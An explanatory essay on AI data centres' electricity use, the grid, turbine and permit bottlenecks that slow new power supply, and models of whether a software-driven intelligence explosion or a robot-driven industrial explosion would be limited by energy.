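Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, up 17% from about 415 in 2024. The 2025 figure is equivalent to an average of 55 gigawatts, or roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. Consumption at data centres built mainly for AI grew by 50%.

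Epoch AI estimated that AI capacity was 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of chips that the five largest manufacturers had sold by the chips' rated power, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. The estimate is the power those chips would need if they all ran at full power at once, so actual use is lower. It also includes any chips still in storage because there is no building with electricity for them.

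The two estimates agree reasonably well. The IEA projects that all data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and that AI-focused ones will triple their consumption by then. Our World in Data describes a split in which AI-focused data centres would use about half of that total. This implies that they used around 160 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 18 gigawatts. A fleet that grew quickly during the year and ended it with 30 gigawatts of capacity could plausibly have averaged that much.

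Thirty gigawatts is only about the peak demand of New York State, but AI's demand for power is hard to meet because it grows so quickly. If capacity doubles every year, developers have to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 60 in 2027 and 120 in 2028. They also want much of it in a few places. A site that uses twice as much power as its predecessor needs a far stronger connection at one point on the grid, even if the country as a whole has electricity to spare.

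### Why delivery takes years

Developers can build one of the largest AI data centres on empty land in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Most of what is needed to supply it with electricity takes longer.

Before a new data centre or power station can connect to the grid, the grid operator has to work out how it will change the flow of power and which lines need upgrading. Operators have a large backlog of these studies. According to Works in Progress, the median American power plant's wait for a connection has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. The magazine stresses that this does not mean an energy shortage. Some of the missing electricity would come from plants that are also waiting to connect.

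The queues also contain many projects that will never be built. Latitude Media reports that in Texas, the queue of large customers asking for power nearly quadrupled in one year. A developer can apply in several places and build in only one, so the length of the queue exaggerates demand. But each speculative application still takes up an engineer's time and delays the serious ones behind it.

A successful applicant may then have to wait for grid upgrades. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts strains the local lines, and S&P Global notes that the upgrades can include large transformers and circuit breakers. Every large site needs transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, and the law firm Foley & Lardner says the wait for big ones has gone from months to years. Where the grid needs major new infrastructure, the delay can reach a decade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

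Engineers now pack chips so densely that the electrical equipment that powers them is harder to supply. By 2027 a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. The IEA expects such racks to strain the supply of transformers and power electronics, some of which rely on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

Gas turbines are also scarce. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers have a backlog of several years. The average cost of building a gas plant has risen from about $1,000 per kilowatt a decade ago to more than $3,000, according to an investor quoted in Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. Higher prices should eventually persuade manufacturers to expand, but they remember earlier booms that ended with idle factories, and a new production line takes years to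 pay for itself.

Permits cause further delay. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, complains that a patchwork of regulations for data centres, power stations and transmission lines causes waits of years. American electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year for two decades, so regulators had little reason to speed up permits.

Money helps least against local opposition. New York decided to pause construction of large data centres, a decision that Faster, Please! discusses with an energy economist. Latitude Media reports that bans are spreading elsewhere, with support from both parties. Residents worry about pollution and their electricity bills.

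The evidence on how AI affects electricity bills is mixed. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory which found that American states with faster growth in electricity demand tended to have lower retail prices. This can happen when a grid has spare capacity, because new customers help to pay the fixed costs of existing lines. Where capacity is tight, the grid must expand to serve new customers, and everyone shares the cost. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres.

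### The dispute over the power bottleneck

Many people close to the industry consider power the main limit on AI. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (McGeady, Majkut and colleagues, 2025) calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said in 2025 that the natural limit to AI was electricity, not chips. In October 2025, four months after his essay on cheap intelligence, Altman argued in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler) that energy was the binding constraint on building chips. Grid operators in Texas, the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest have warned of possible shortfalls.

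Chips that their owners cannot use would be the best evidence for this view. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said his biggest problem was now a shortage of power and of finished buildings close to it, rather than a shortage of chips. He said he might have chips in stock that he could not plug in. Microsoft can pay almost any price for electricity, so high prices cannot explain the shortage of power.

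In the example above, each kilowatt of accelerators costs $8,000 to $10,000 a year in hardware and buildings. The owner of a finished gigawatt site with no electricity therefore loses roughly $750 million a month, while the electricity itself would cost about $58 million a month. A developer would pay several times the normal price for power that arrived a year earlier, and McGeady and colleagues treat "speed-to-power", how soon a site can start running, as the key to the whole market.

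"Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?", an article Epoch AI published in December 2025, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky's guide, which Epoch AI published in July 2026, gives the main reasons. American electricity generation has barely grown for decades, but demand was also flat, and prices after inflation have changed little since the early 2000s. If the country had been unable to build power stations, prices should have risen, so the slow growth may only reflect a lack of demand for more electricity. Electricity also costs so little compared with hardware that anyone who can afford the chips can probably afford whatever it takes to power them.

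This reply is strongest for a single developer. A company willing to pay double for a turbine can buy one that would otherwise have gone to a utility, and the utility will wait instead. S&P Global similarly expects grid limits to create a premium for fast supply, with data centres still getting their electricity. But outbidding other customers does not produce more turbines, so it works well only while AI takes a small share of the world's electrical equipment. If AI's needs double every year, that share will grow until even the richest buyer has to wait for new factories.

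Flat prices over two decades are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show only that supply could keep up when demand hardly grew. The workers, factories and permit offices needed for rapid growth may no longer exist, and the long queues suggest that rebuilding them is slow.

Some people who warn about a power shortage would profit from one. Latitude Media notes that equipment makers and land developers sell more when customers fear a bottleneck, and that existing power producers gain from high prices. Large cloud companies may benefit from encouraging others to build too much. The warnings could still be right, but these interests are a reason to trust records of past events more than forecasts.

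Those records show strain more than failure. A speaker at the consultancy Bain & Company recalled expecting the industry to hit a wall within a year and conceded that "we haven't hit a wall". The largest sites have kept growing quickly even while people were calling power the binding limit. Epoch AI calls power "a key constraint", which is compatible with its December argument because a constraint can raise costs and determine where companies build without slowing them much.

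Power may also not be the scarcest input. Developers need more capital than their own profits provide. The IEA also reports a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, and expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. If memory limits the number of chips that factories can produce, an extra power station adds nothing to the world's computing power. Power is more likely to become the main limit if these other shortages ease.

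### Ways around the grid

The quickest way to avoid the queue for a grid connection is to generate electricity on site. The AI company xAI used gas turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre in Memphis running in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked nearby. Other developers have used jet engines mounted on trailers to generate power.

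A data centre with its own gas plant has no grid to fall back on when a turbine breaks down, and its demand can swing by more than half of its capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that the developer therefore needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand. At $3,000 per kilowatt, the plant costs $3,900 to $5,100 for each kilowatt of accelerators. Even if the owner wrote off the whole plant over five years, it would add only about $800 to $1,000 a year before fuel and interest, roughly a tenth of the cost of the hardware.

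A developer can afford its own gas plant if it can get the turbines. The IEA doubts that on-site gas is faster for data centres at scale, because everyone is ordering from the same few manufacturers. Developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects the IEA tracked by satellite.

Solar panels and batteries avoid the turbine backlog. In a sunny place such as Texas, panels produce about 20% of their rated power on average, so supplying a steady kilowatt takes about 5 kilowatts of panels and roughly 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries to last through the night. If panels cost $1 a watt to install and batteries $150 per kilowatt-hour, the total is $7,700 per steady kilowatt. This is more than a gas plant costs to build, but there is no fuel to buy. A gigawatt site would need about 100 square kilometres of land.

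Bad weather is the main weakness. Ostrovsky notes that today's battery systems run down after a few hours, so covering a cloudy week with batteries alone would take far more of them. A developer could instead keep a few gas engines for such weeks or shut down some of the chips.

Shutting down briefly would also make it easier for data centres to use the grid. Grid operators build for the busiest hours of the year, such as hot afternoons when air conditioners are running, so they have spare capacity at other times. Ostrovsky reports that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if new data centres cut back enough in those busiest hours to reduce their annual electricity use by 0.25%. That is two and a half times the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing researchers at Duke University, reports that about 100 gigawatts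 could connect soon without new power stations or lines.

A cut of 0.25% is equivalent to 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, which would waste about $23 of the $9,000 annual cost of an accelerator and its building. Developers would lose far less from this than from waiting years for a connection, yet not all of them have accepted such a cut.

One reason is that tens of thousands of chips work in step during a training run, so shutting some of them down can interrupt all the others. Another is that, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, regulators increasingly assume that AI sites cannot reduce their demand, so they plan for every customer to draw full power at once. Markets reward power producers for cutting output when there is too much electricity, but no comparable system rewards large customers for using less when there is too little. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing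 the Grid* reports that an advisory board suggested companies send some users' queries to regions with spare power, though the board still saw a need for new gas, solar, wind and batteries. The 76 gigawatts is also a national total, and a particular site may need a stronger local line whatever its owner agrees to.

Developers can also spread one training run over several sites. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, while a leading training run could need 10 gigawatts by 2030 if the trend continues. In October 2025, Epoch AI illustrated how a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart could share a 10-gigawatt run. Each site would process different data and exchange its results with the others over fibre-optic cable. Epoch AI expected developers to build single sites of several gigawatts first, presumably because one large site is simpler to run. Splitting a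 run does not reduce the total electricity it needs, but it lets a developer use several smaller power connections instead of waiting for one very large one.

Some companies want to put data centres in orbit, where sunlight is almost continuous and there are no local residents to object. The main difficulty is heat. Air and water carry heat away from a data centre on Earth, but in a vacuum it can only leave as radiation. At 27°C, an ideal surface radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt data centre would need 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface, or a panel half that size if both sides faced empty space. The podcast *AI scaling pathways* describes radiators "the size of a small town" and treats the cost as an open question. Nobody operates an orbital data centre near this scale, and one seems unlikely to relieve a shortage of transformers this decade.

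### What a limit on power would do to AI

Total computing capacity grows because developers use more electricity and because each unit of electricity does more computing. The two growth rates multiply. The electrical power of the largest AI data centres has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Their computing capacity has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Computing per watt has therefore grown about 1.4-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's separate estimate of a 40% annual improvement in AI hardware.

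That improvement would continue for a time even if the supply of electricity stopped growing. The table shows how much computation AI developers would have under different limits.

| Growth in power | Yearly growth in computing | Computing after five years | Time to reach 100 times today's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 5 times today's | 13.7 years |
| 20% a year | 1.7-fold | 13 times | 8.9 years |
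| Doubling every two years | 2.0-fold | 30 times | 6.7 years |
| Doubling every year | 2.8-fold | 172 times | 4.5 years |

A complete freeze would therefore be serious, because reaching 100 times today's computing would take about nine years longer than on the current path. Even that pace would require owners to keep replacing working chips with newer ones, which is expensive when they would rather keep both.

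Queues, turbine backlogs and local bans slow the growth of the power supply, but nothing in the delivery chain stops it, and developers already have many sites under construction. If power doubled every two years instead of every year, AI would reach the same 100-fold increase about two years late. A single twelve-month delay in supply, followed by growth at the old rate, would set AI back by at most twelve months. Such delays matter a great deal to a company racing its competitors, but they are far too short to decide whether a Singularity ever happens.

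The table measures raw computing rather than useful work. According to the IEA, some newer uses of AI, such as long tasks for AI agents, take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query, so demand can use up new capacity very quickly. Yet the energy needed for a given task has lately fallen by a factor of at least ten a year. Hardware improvements of 40% a year explain only a small part of that drop, and most of the rest comes from better software.

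## Whether an intelligence explosion needs more energy

Better software lets AI developers get more work out of the same chips and electricity. If AI systems could keep making such improvements themselves, an intelligence explosion might happen without any new power stations. That depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find and how much computing it takes to test them.

### Three feedback loops

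Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software feedback loop, AI systems develop better training methods and other software for existing chips. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

The software loop can run on a fixed supply of electricity because it uses a fixed stock of chips. Better chips can also run on a fixed supply because they perform more FLOP per joule, but they still have to be manufactured. Only the production loop needs an electricity supply that grows with the number of chips.

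Forethought estimates how far each loop could go before reaching a physical limit. It measures this in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the software's efficiency.

| Feedback loop | Electricity needed to run the chips | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | No more than now | About a trillion-fold (10^12) |
| Chip technology | No more than now | About 100-fold with present kinds of chip, or a million-fold near the Landauer limit |
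| Chip production | Grows with the number of chips | About 100,000-fold with sunlight on Earth, and another billion-fold with all the Sun's output |

The gains from the three loops multiply, so together they could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10^23 using energy captured on Earth. Software and chip technology account for a factor of 10^18. On these figures, most of the possible improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, would not require generating more power for AI.

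The software estimate is the least certain. Forethought assumes that training a future model takes 10^29 FLOP, which is 100,000 times the computation in a human lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore cut training computation by a factor of 100,000, if each operation is equally useful. Forethought then assumes a further gain of between 10^4 and 10^10 times from better teaching material and algorithms free of the brain's biological constraints, and uses the middle of that range. The human brain is some evidence that the first gain is possible, but there is no comparable evidence for the further gain, and Forethought presents the calculation as a rough research note.

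### The software loop as an equation

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, restates a common model of the software loop. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research done by people:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

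For AI research, A stands for efficiency, meaning how much research work an AI system does with each unit of compute. Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed amount of compute C. The labour is then C × A, and putting that in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). As efficiency improves, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

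For example, suppose λ is 0.8, A starts at 1, and efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 1 per year. If that rate held, efficiency would multiply by 2.7 every year.

With β at 0.5, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^1.3. Its solution is A = (1 − 0.3t)^(−1/0.3), where t is time in years. The term in brackets reaches zero at t = 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Efficiency passes every finite level before then.

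If β is 1.0, the equation becomes dA/dt = A^0.8, whose solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5. Efficiency still improves without limit, but its growth rate falls to half its starting level after five years.

If a government caps the developer's electricity and compute falls by half, research begins at 57% of its former speed, since 0.5^0.8 is 0.57. With β at 0.5, the asymptote moves from 3.3 years to 5.8.

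| Years from the start | β = 0.5, full compute | β = 0.5, half compute | β = 1.0, full compute | β = 1.0, half compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 21 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2,150 | 11 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 5 | past the asymptote | 730 | 32 | 9.7 |

Within this model, a power cap delays the explosion but does not prevent it. Compute affects the pace, but only λ and β determine whether growth speeds up. The government would have to remove about 94% of the compute to postpone the asymptote to 33 years. If β were 1.0, extra power stations would not help a developer much, because growth would still slow down.

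*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) treats energy as a bounded resource, alongside compute, data and capital. It proves that if capability I improves at a rate of at least a × I^p, with p above 1, capability becomes infinite no later than time I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1)), where I₀ is its starting level. With p at 1.3 and both a and I₀ at 1, that is the same 3.3 years. The paper also converts a facility's power, cooling, memory and bandwidth into ceilings on the rate of improvement, and shows when these ceilings alone rule out a runaway. If the rate can never exceed a fixed number, capability grows at most linearly.

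The difference comes from how much research a fixed supply of power can support. In the equation Ord restates, software keeps improving, so the same chips eventually do unlimited research. Real chips with limited power can perform only so many operations a second, and each operation can be only so useful. Limited energy therefore rules out infinite growth, as Chalmers accepted, but a limit anywhere near Forethought's trillion-fold figure would be too high to prevent a Singularity.

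### Whether research can do without more experiments

The equation leaves out the compute that AI researchers need to test their ideas by training models. A million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the same chips. This is an instance of the general bottleneck problem, and its severity depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that elasticity. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and examined how research compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their two estimates differ greatly.

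They got an elasticity of 2.58 when they measured compute as an amount of computation, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily. The elasticity fell to −0.10 when they instead counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its newest model. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

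The estimates disagree because the price of a FLOP fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of an experiment as large as the newest models rose faster than wages because those models grew so quickly. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Measured by the price of a FLOP, compute took a larger share as it got cheaper, which means companies were using it to replace other things. Measured by the price of an experiment, its share grew even as it got more expensive, so companies probably cannot do without it.

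Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and assumed that every company had always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, which especially weakens the estimate near zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different split for the same year, with 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

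The energy argument depends heavily on this elasticity. If it is above 1, an explosion requires only that λ exceed β, as before. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits the total research effort however many artificial researchers there are. An explosion would then require a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With β at 0.5, efficiency would eventually grow only with the square of time.

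An elasticity of exactly 1 is a middle case, where the result depends on how much compute contributes to research. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the explosion fails if compute's weight in the research effort exceeds 37.5%.

If experiments are indispensable, the software loop is limited by the power supply. Faster progress would need more experiments, and so more chips and electricity, and the queues for transformers and turbines would delay an intelligence explosion as they delay other projects. This is the best argument that energy matters to the software loop.

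The main reply is that AI systems might learn more from small experiments. If results from a training run a thousandth of the full size carry over to the largest models, the same compute is enough for a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to learn from small experiments as fixed, but AI systems that kept getting better at it would gradually ease the compute bottleneck.

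The history of algorithms gives some reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of AI model with and without certain innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the amount of training compute contributed a factor of about 2,700, while changes that help equally at any size contributed a factor of only 2.6.

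Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the amount of training compute available. Progress on a fixed stock of chips would then stop. They also offer a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. After 1973, expensive fuel led inventors to work on saving energy. A cap on power might similarly lead AI researchers to work on algorithms for smaller runs, though nobody knows how many such algorithms there are to find.

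AI might also improve only some parts of the process. If two stages of training use equal amounts of compute and AI can speed up only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth for this reason, with rapid progress on tasks whose results a computer can easily check and slower progress elsewhere.

### How short each round can get

Ord has a different objection to the vertical asymptote, one that would apply even with unlimited electricity. In the equation, every improvement immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, an AI system has to design its successor, and someone has to train and test that successor before it can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time.

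Suppose each round of improvement increases efficiency by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, efficiency rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. If the improvements fed back continuously, this rule would make efficiency infinite in a finite time. If each round takes six months, efficiency passes 3 million after two and a half years but never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period.

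An asymptote is possible only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Chalmers's speed explosion meets this condition because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ord traces the idea to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If the rounds instead last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit.

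Ord considers it very unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes could shrink towards zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the model's ability. Better methods for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, take months to put into use. A successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

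He thinks an explosion might therefore go through several phases. Progress would start at the exponential pace of human research and speed up as AI shortened each round of improvement. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle into a much faster exponential. For example, if the shortest possible round took a month and improved efficiency by 20%, efficiency would rise almost ninefold a year. Eventually progress would level off near some ceiling.

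Limited electricity could lengthen each round as well as reduce the amount of research. A training run of a fixed number of FLOP takes twice as long on half the compute. A power cap might therefore lower the final exponential growth rate, a more lasting effect than a delay of two or three years.

Ord's argument against infinite growth is convincing, but the Singularity does not require infinite growth. He points out that AI that made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that the software loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, but could fit in as many as ten. Three years of progress in one would severely test governments and safety researchers, but it is far from the unlimited growth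 in the equation.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Researchers can test the loop by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. This ratio, called the return to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. It equals λ/β in the equation, so it was 1.6 in the explosive example and 0.8 in the one that slowed down. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1 and AI can do all the research.

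Inputs are fairly easy to estimate, since the number of employees at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. Efficiency is harder to estimate, and the figures collected by Cunningham et al. and Tadepalli vary enormously.

| What researchers measured | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5-fold |
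| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold |
| All stages of developing a model | 3.5-fold in one estimate, 10-fold in another |
| Running a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at any scale | 1.09-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. A method that makes training more efficient does not necessarily make the finished model more efficient to run. The individual figures are also imprecise. The 3.2-fold gain, for instance, has a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8. There is little public information about how much compute companies have used for training since 2024.

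Cunningham and colleagues use available figures to assess whether AI progress could already accelerate without more people or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They put growth in both efficiency and research inputs at about threefold a year, so the return to research is 1. Each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. The feedback loop between AI capability and research can therefore sustain itself if one more point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

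Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a later model makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and the researchers think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

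That result depends on uncertain assumptions. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold, the threshold rises to about 42%. Cunningham and colleagues also believe the effect of each point is increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. However, OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months, so research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. That would make the return to research lower.

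Tadepalli reaches a more balanced conclusion with a different model, in which AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and to do them with less and less compute, both quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, people slow progress because they still have to do the remaining tasks. When AI becomes able to do more tasks but doesn't become more efficient, the same compute has to cover more work, so the number of artificial researchers does not increase.

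He measures the range of tasks by how quickly AI systems are becoming able to complete longer assignments. By this measure, the return is 3.45, well above the required 1. For efficiency, the return is only 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Earlier estimates of the return to software research are also close to the threshold, including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

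When Tadepalli drew random values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. His finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases is more reliable. He suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should try to slow efficiency gains. In his model, lowering the return by about 6% would be enough at the central estimate, whereas in Ord's equation even halving the compute only causes a delay. However, measuring a building's electricity use is much easier than preventing people from developing new ideas about software.

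A return as low as 1.07 would also make the power supply more important. In Ord's equation, with λ still at 0.8 and the same starting growth rate, the asymptote would come after 19 years instead of 3.3, and halving the compute would delay it to 33 years. An explosion that slow would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth for most of a decade, and developers would have plenty of time to build more power stations.

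Tadepalli leaves out the compute needed for experiments. A shortage of electricity could do most to stop the software loop by limiting this compute. The historical figures can't show how serious that limit would be, because they come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips. Software might improve much more slowly if the supply of chips and electricity stopped growing.

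## How fast and how far total energy use could grow

If software alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion, AI will need more chips and electricity. AI-controlled robots might build chip plants and power stations, then use their output to build more. The speed of this growth depends partly on how quickly a power source generates as much energy as it took to make. Its limit depends on how much sunlight the Earth receives and how much heat the planet can shed.

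### Energy payback time

A power source's energy payback time is how long it has to run to generate the energy used to build it. A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 megajoules a day has a payback time of ten days.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses this idea to work out how fast an energy supply could multiply. Let P be the output of all existing panels and T their payback time. If all the output goes into making new panels, then

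dP/dt = P/T

and the growth rate is 1/T. If only a fraction s of the output goes into new panels, the growth rate is s/T.

Binder puts T at about 1.6 years for American solar power with present methods. At best, the panels' output could then double every 13 months if all of it went into making new panels. If only a tenth did, doubling would take 11 years. Solar power has grown faster than that because panel factories also run on coal, gas and hydropower.

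The same limit applies to every industry, since steelworks need steel and machine tools are needed to make machine tools. Binder finds that energy takes the longest to produce as much as was used to build it. With factories running at emergency rates, free energy would cut the shortest possible doubling time of a fully automated economy only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

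### The industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note for Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop to start after an intelligence explosion, because AI will probably master research before manual work. The loop would be slower than the intelligence explosion at first, because a complex factory takes longer to build than an AI system takes to train. Later it would speed up the intelligence explosion by supplying more energy and compute.

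In the first stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Robots then replace the workers and begin to build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how quickly the number of robots could double. The first estimate uses American manufacturers, which each year produce value equal to about half the worth of their buildings and machines. At that rate, factories that made only factories could double in about two years, or in a year or less if AI ran them much better. The second estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Building new factories as well lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it to about one.

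Both estimates are in money, and neither accounts for whether the energy supply could keep up. According to Binder's figures, an economy that ran on solar power with present methods would take at least 17 months to double, and electricity would be the main bottleneck.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster as robots become cheaper to make, until the number of robots doubles in days or weeks. They point out that fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks. But flies and rats eat food that plants have already grown, so the comparison only shows how quickly complex bodies can multiply when the energy is already available. A sceptic doubts that it would be available for the robots.

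Binder gets similar results from government data. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work. Output would double about once a year, or closer to every two years if solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants replaced fossil fuels. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shortens the doubling time to between four and eight months by letting factories change their methods, for instance by using cheaper machines that wear out sooner.

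Growth would be slower at first, because few robots exist today and the tools to build them are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Even the first doubling means growth of 19% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's whole economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached about 15% at its fastest.

All this assumes AI that can do any human job, and Binder says current systems are not close to that. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* asked who would buy the output once robots had pushed down wages and demand for energy and raw materials had pushed up prices. Binder agrees that physical goods would become more expensive at first, but he expects companies and governments to reinvest most of the output to keep up with their rivals, so consumers would not need to buy it. The forecast therefore depends on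 their choices as well as on engineering. An online post about an interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026) makes the fair criticism that his analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

### How fast solar power could multiply

Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. If the supply doubled every few weeks, owners could use panels that lasted only a year. Binder describes a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and would be stapled to the ground by robots. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would take 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it.

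The factories take energy to build too, and fast growth leaves little time to spread that energy over their output. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. Binder adds up such figures for every step and gets an equation for the growth rate per day, g:

g × (10.4 + 154 × g) = 1

If the factories required no energy, the second term in the brackets would disappear and the supply could double every week. With that term included, g is 0.054 and the supply doubles every 13 days. Delays in building the factories and processing the materials lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

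Nobody has built anything like this system. Manufacturers do not yet produce its light-absorbing layers at commercial scale, and one of the battery's catalysts has lasted only a few hundred hours in tests. Binder also used Anthropic's Claude to help design the system and estimate the size of the factories, which is a good reason for engineers to check the numbers. But the calculation weakens the argument that solar power is inherently too slow to support an industrial explosion. Binder thinks robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could be harder to multiply than energy.

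### Land and materials

Binder's solar panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. Supplying 100 terawatts, five times the world's present energy use, would take 2.5 million square kilometres of panels. Erdil and Besiroglu put all the world's urban and built-up land at only 1.5 million square kilometres. Panels over all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times present use.

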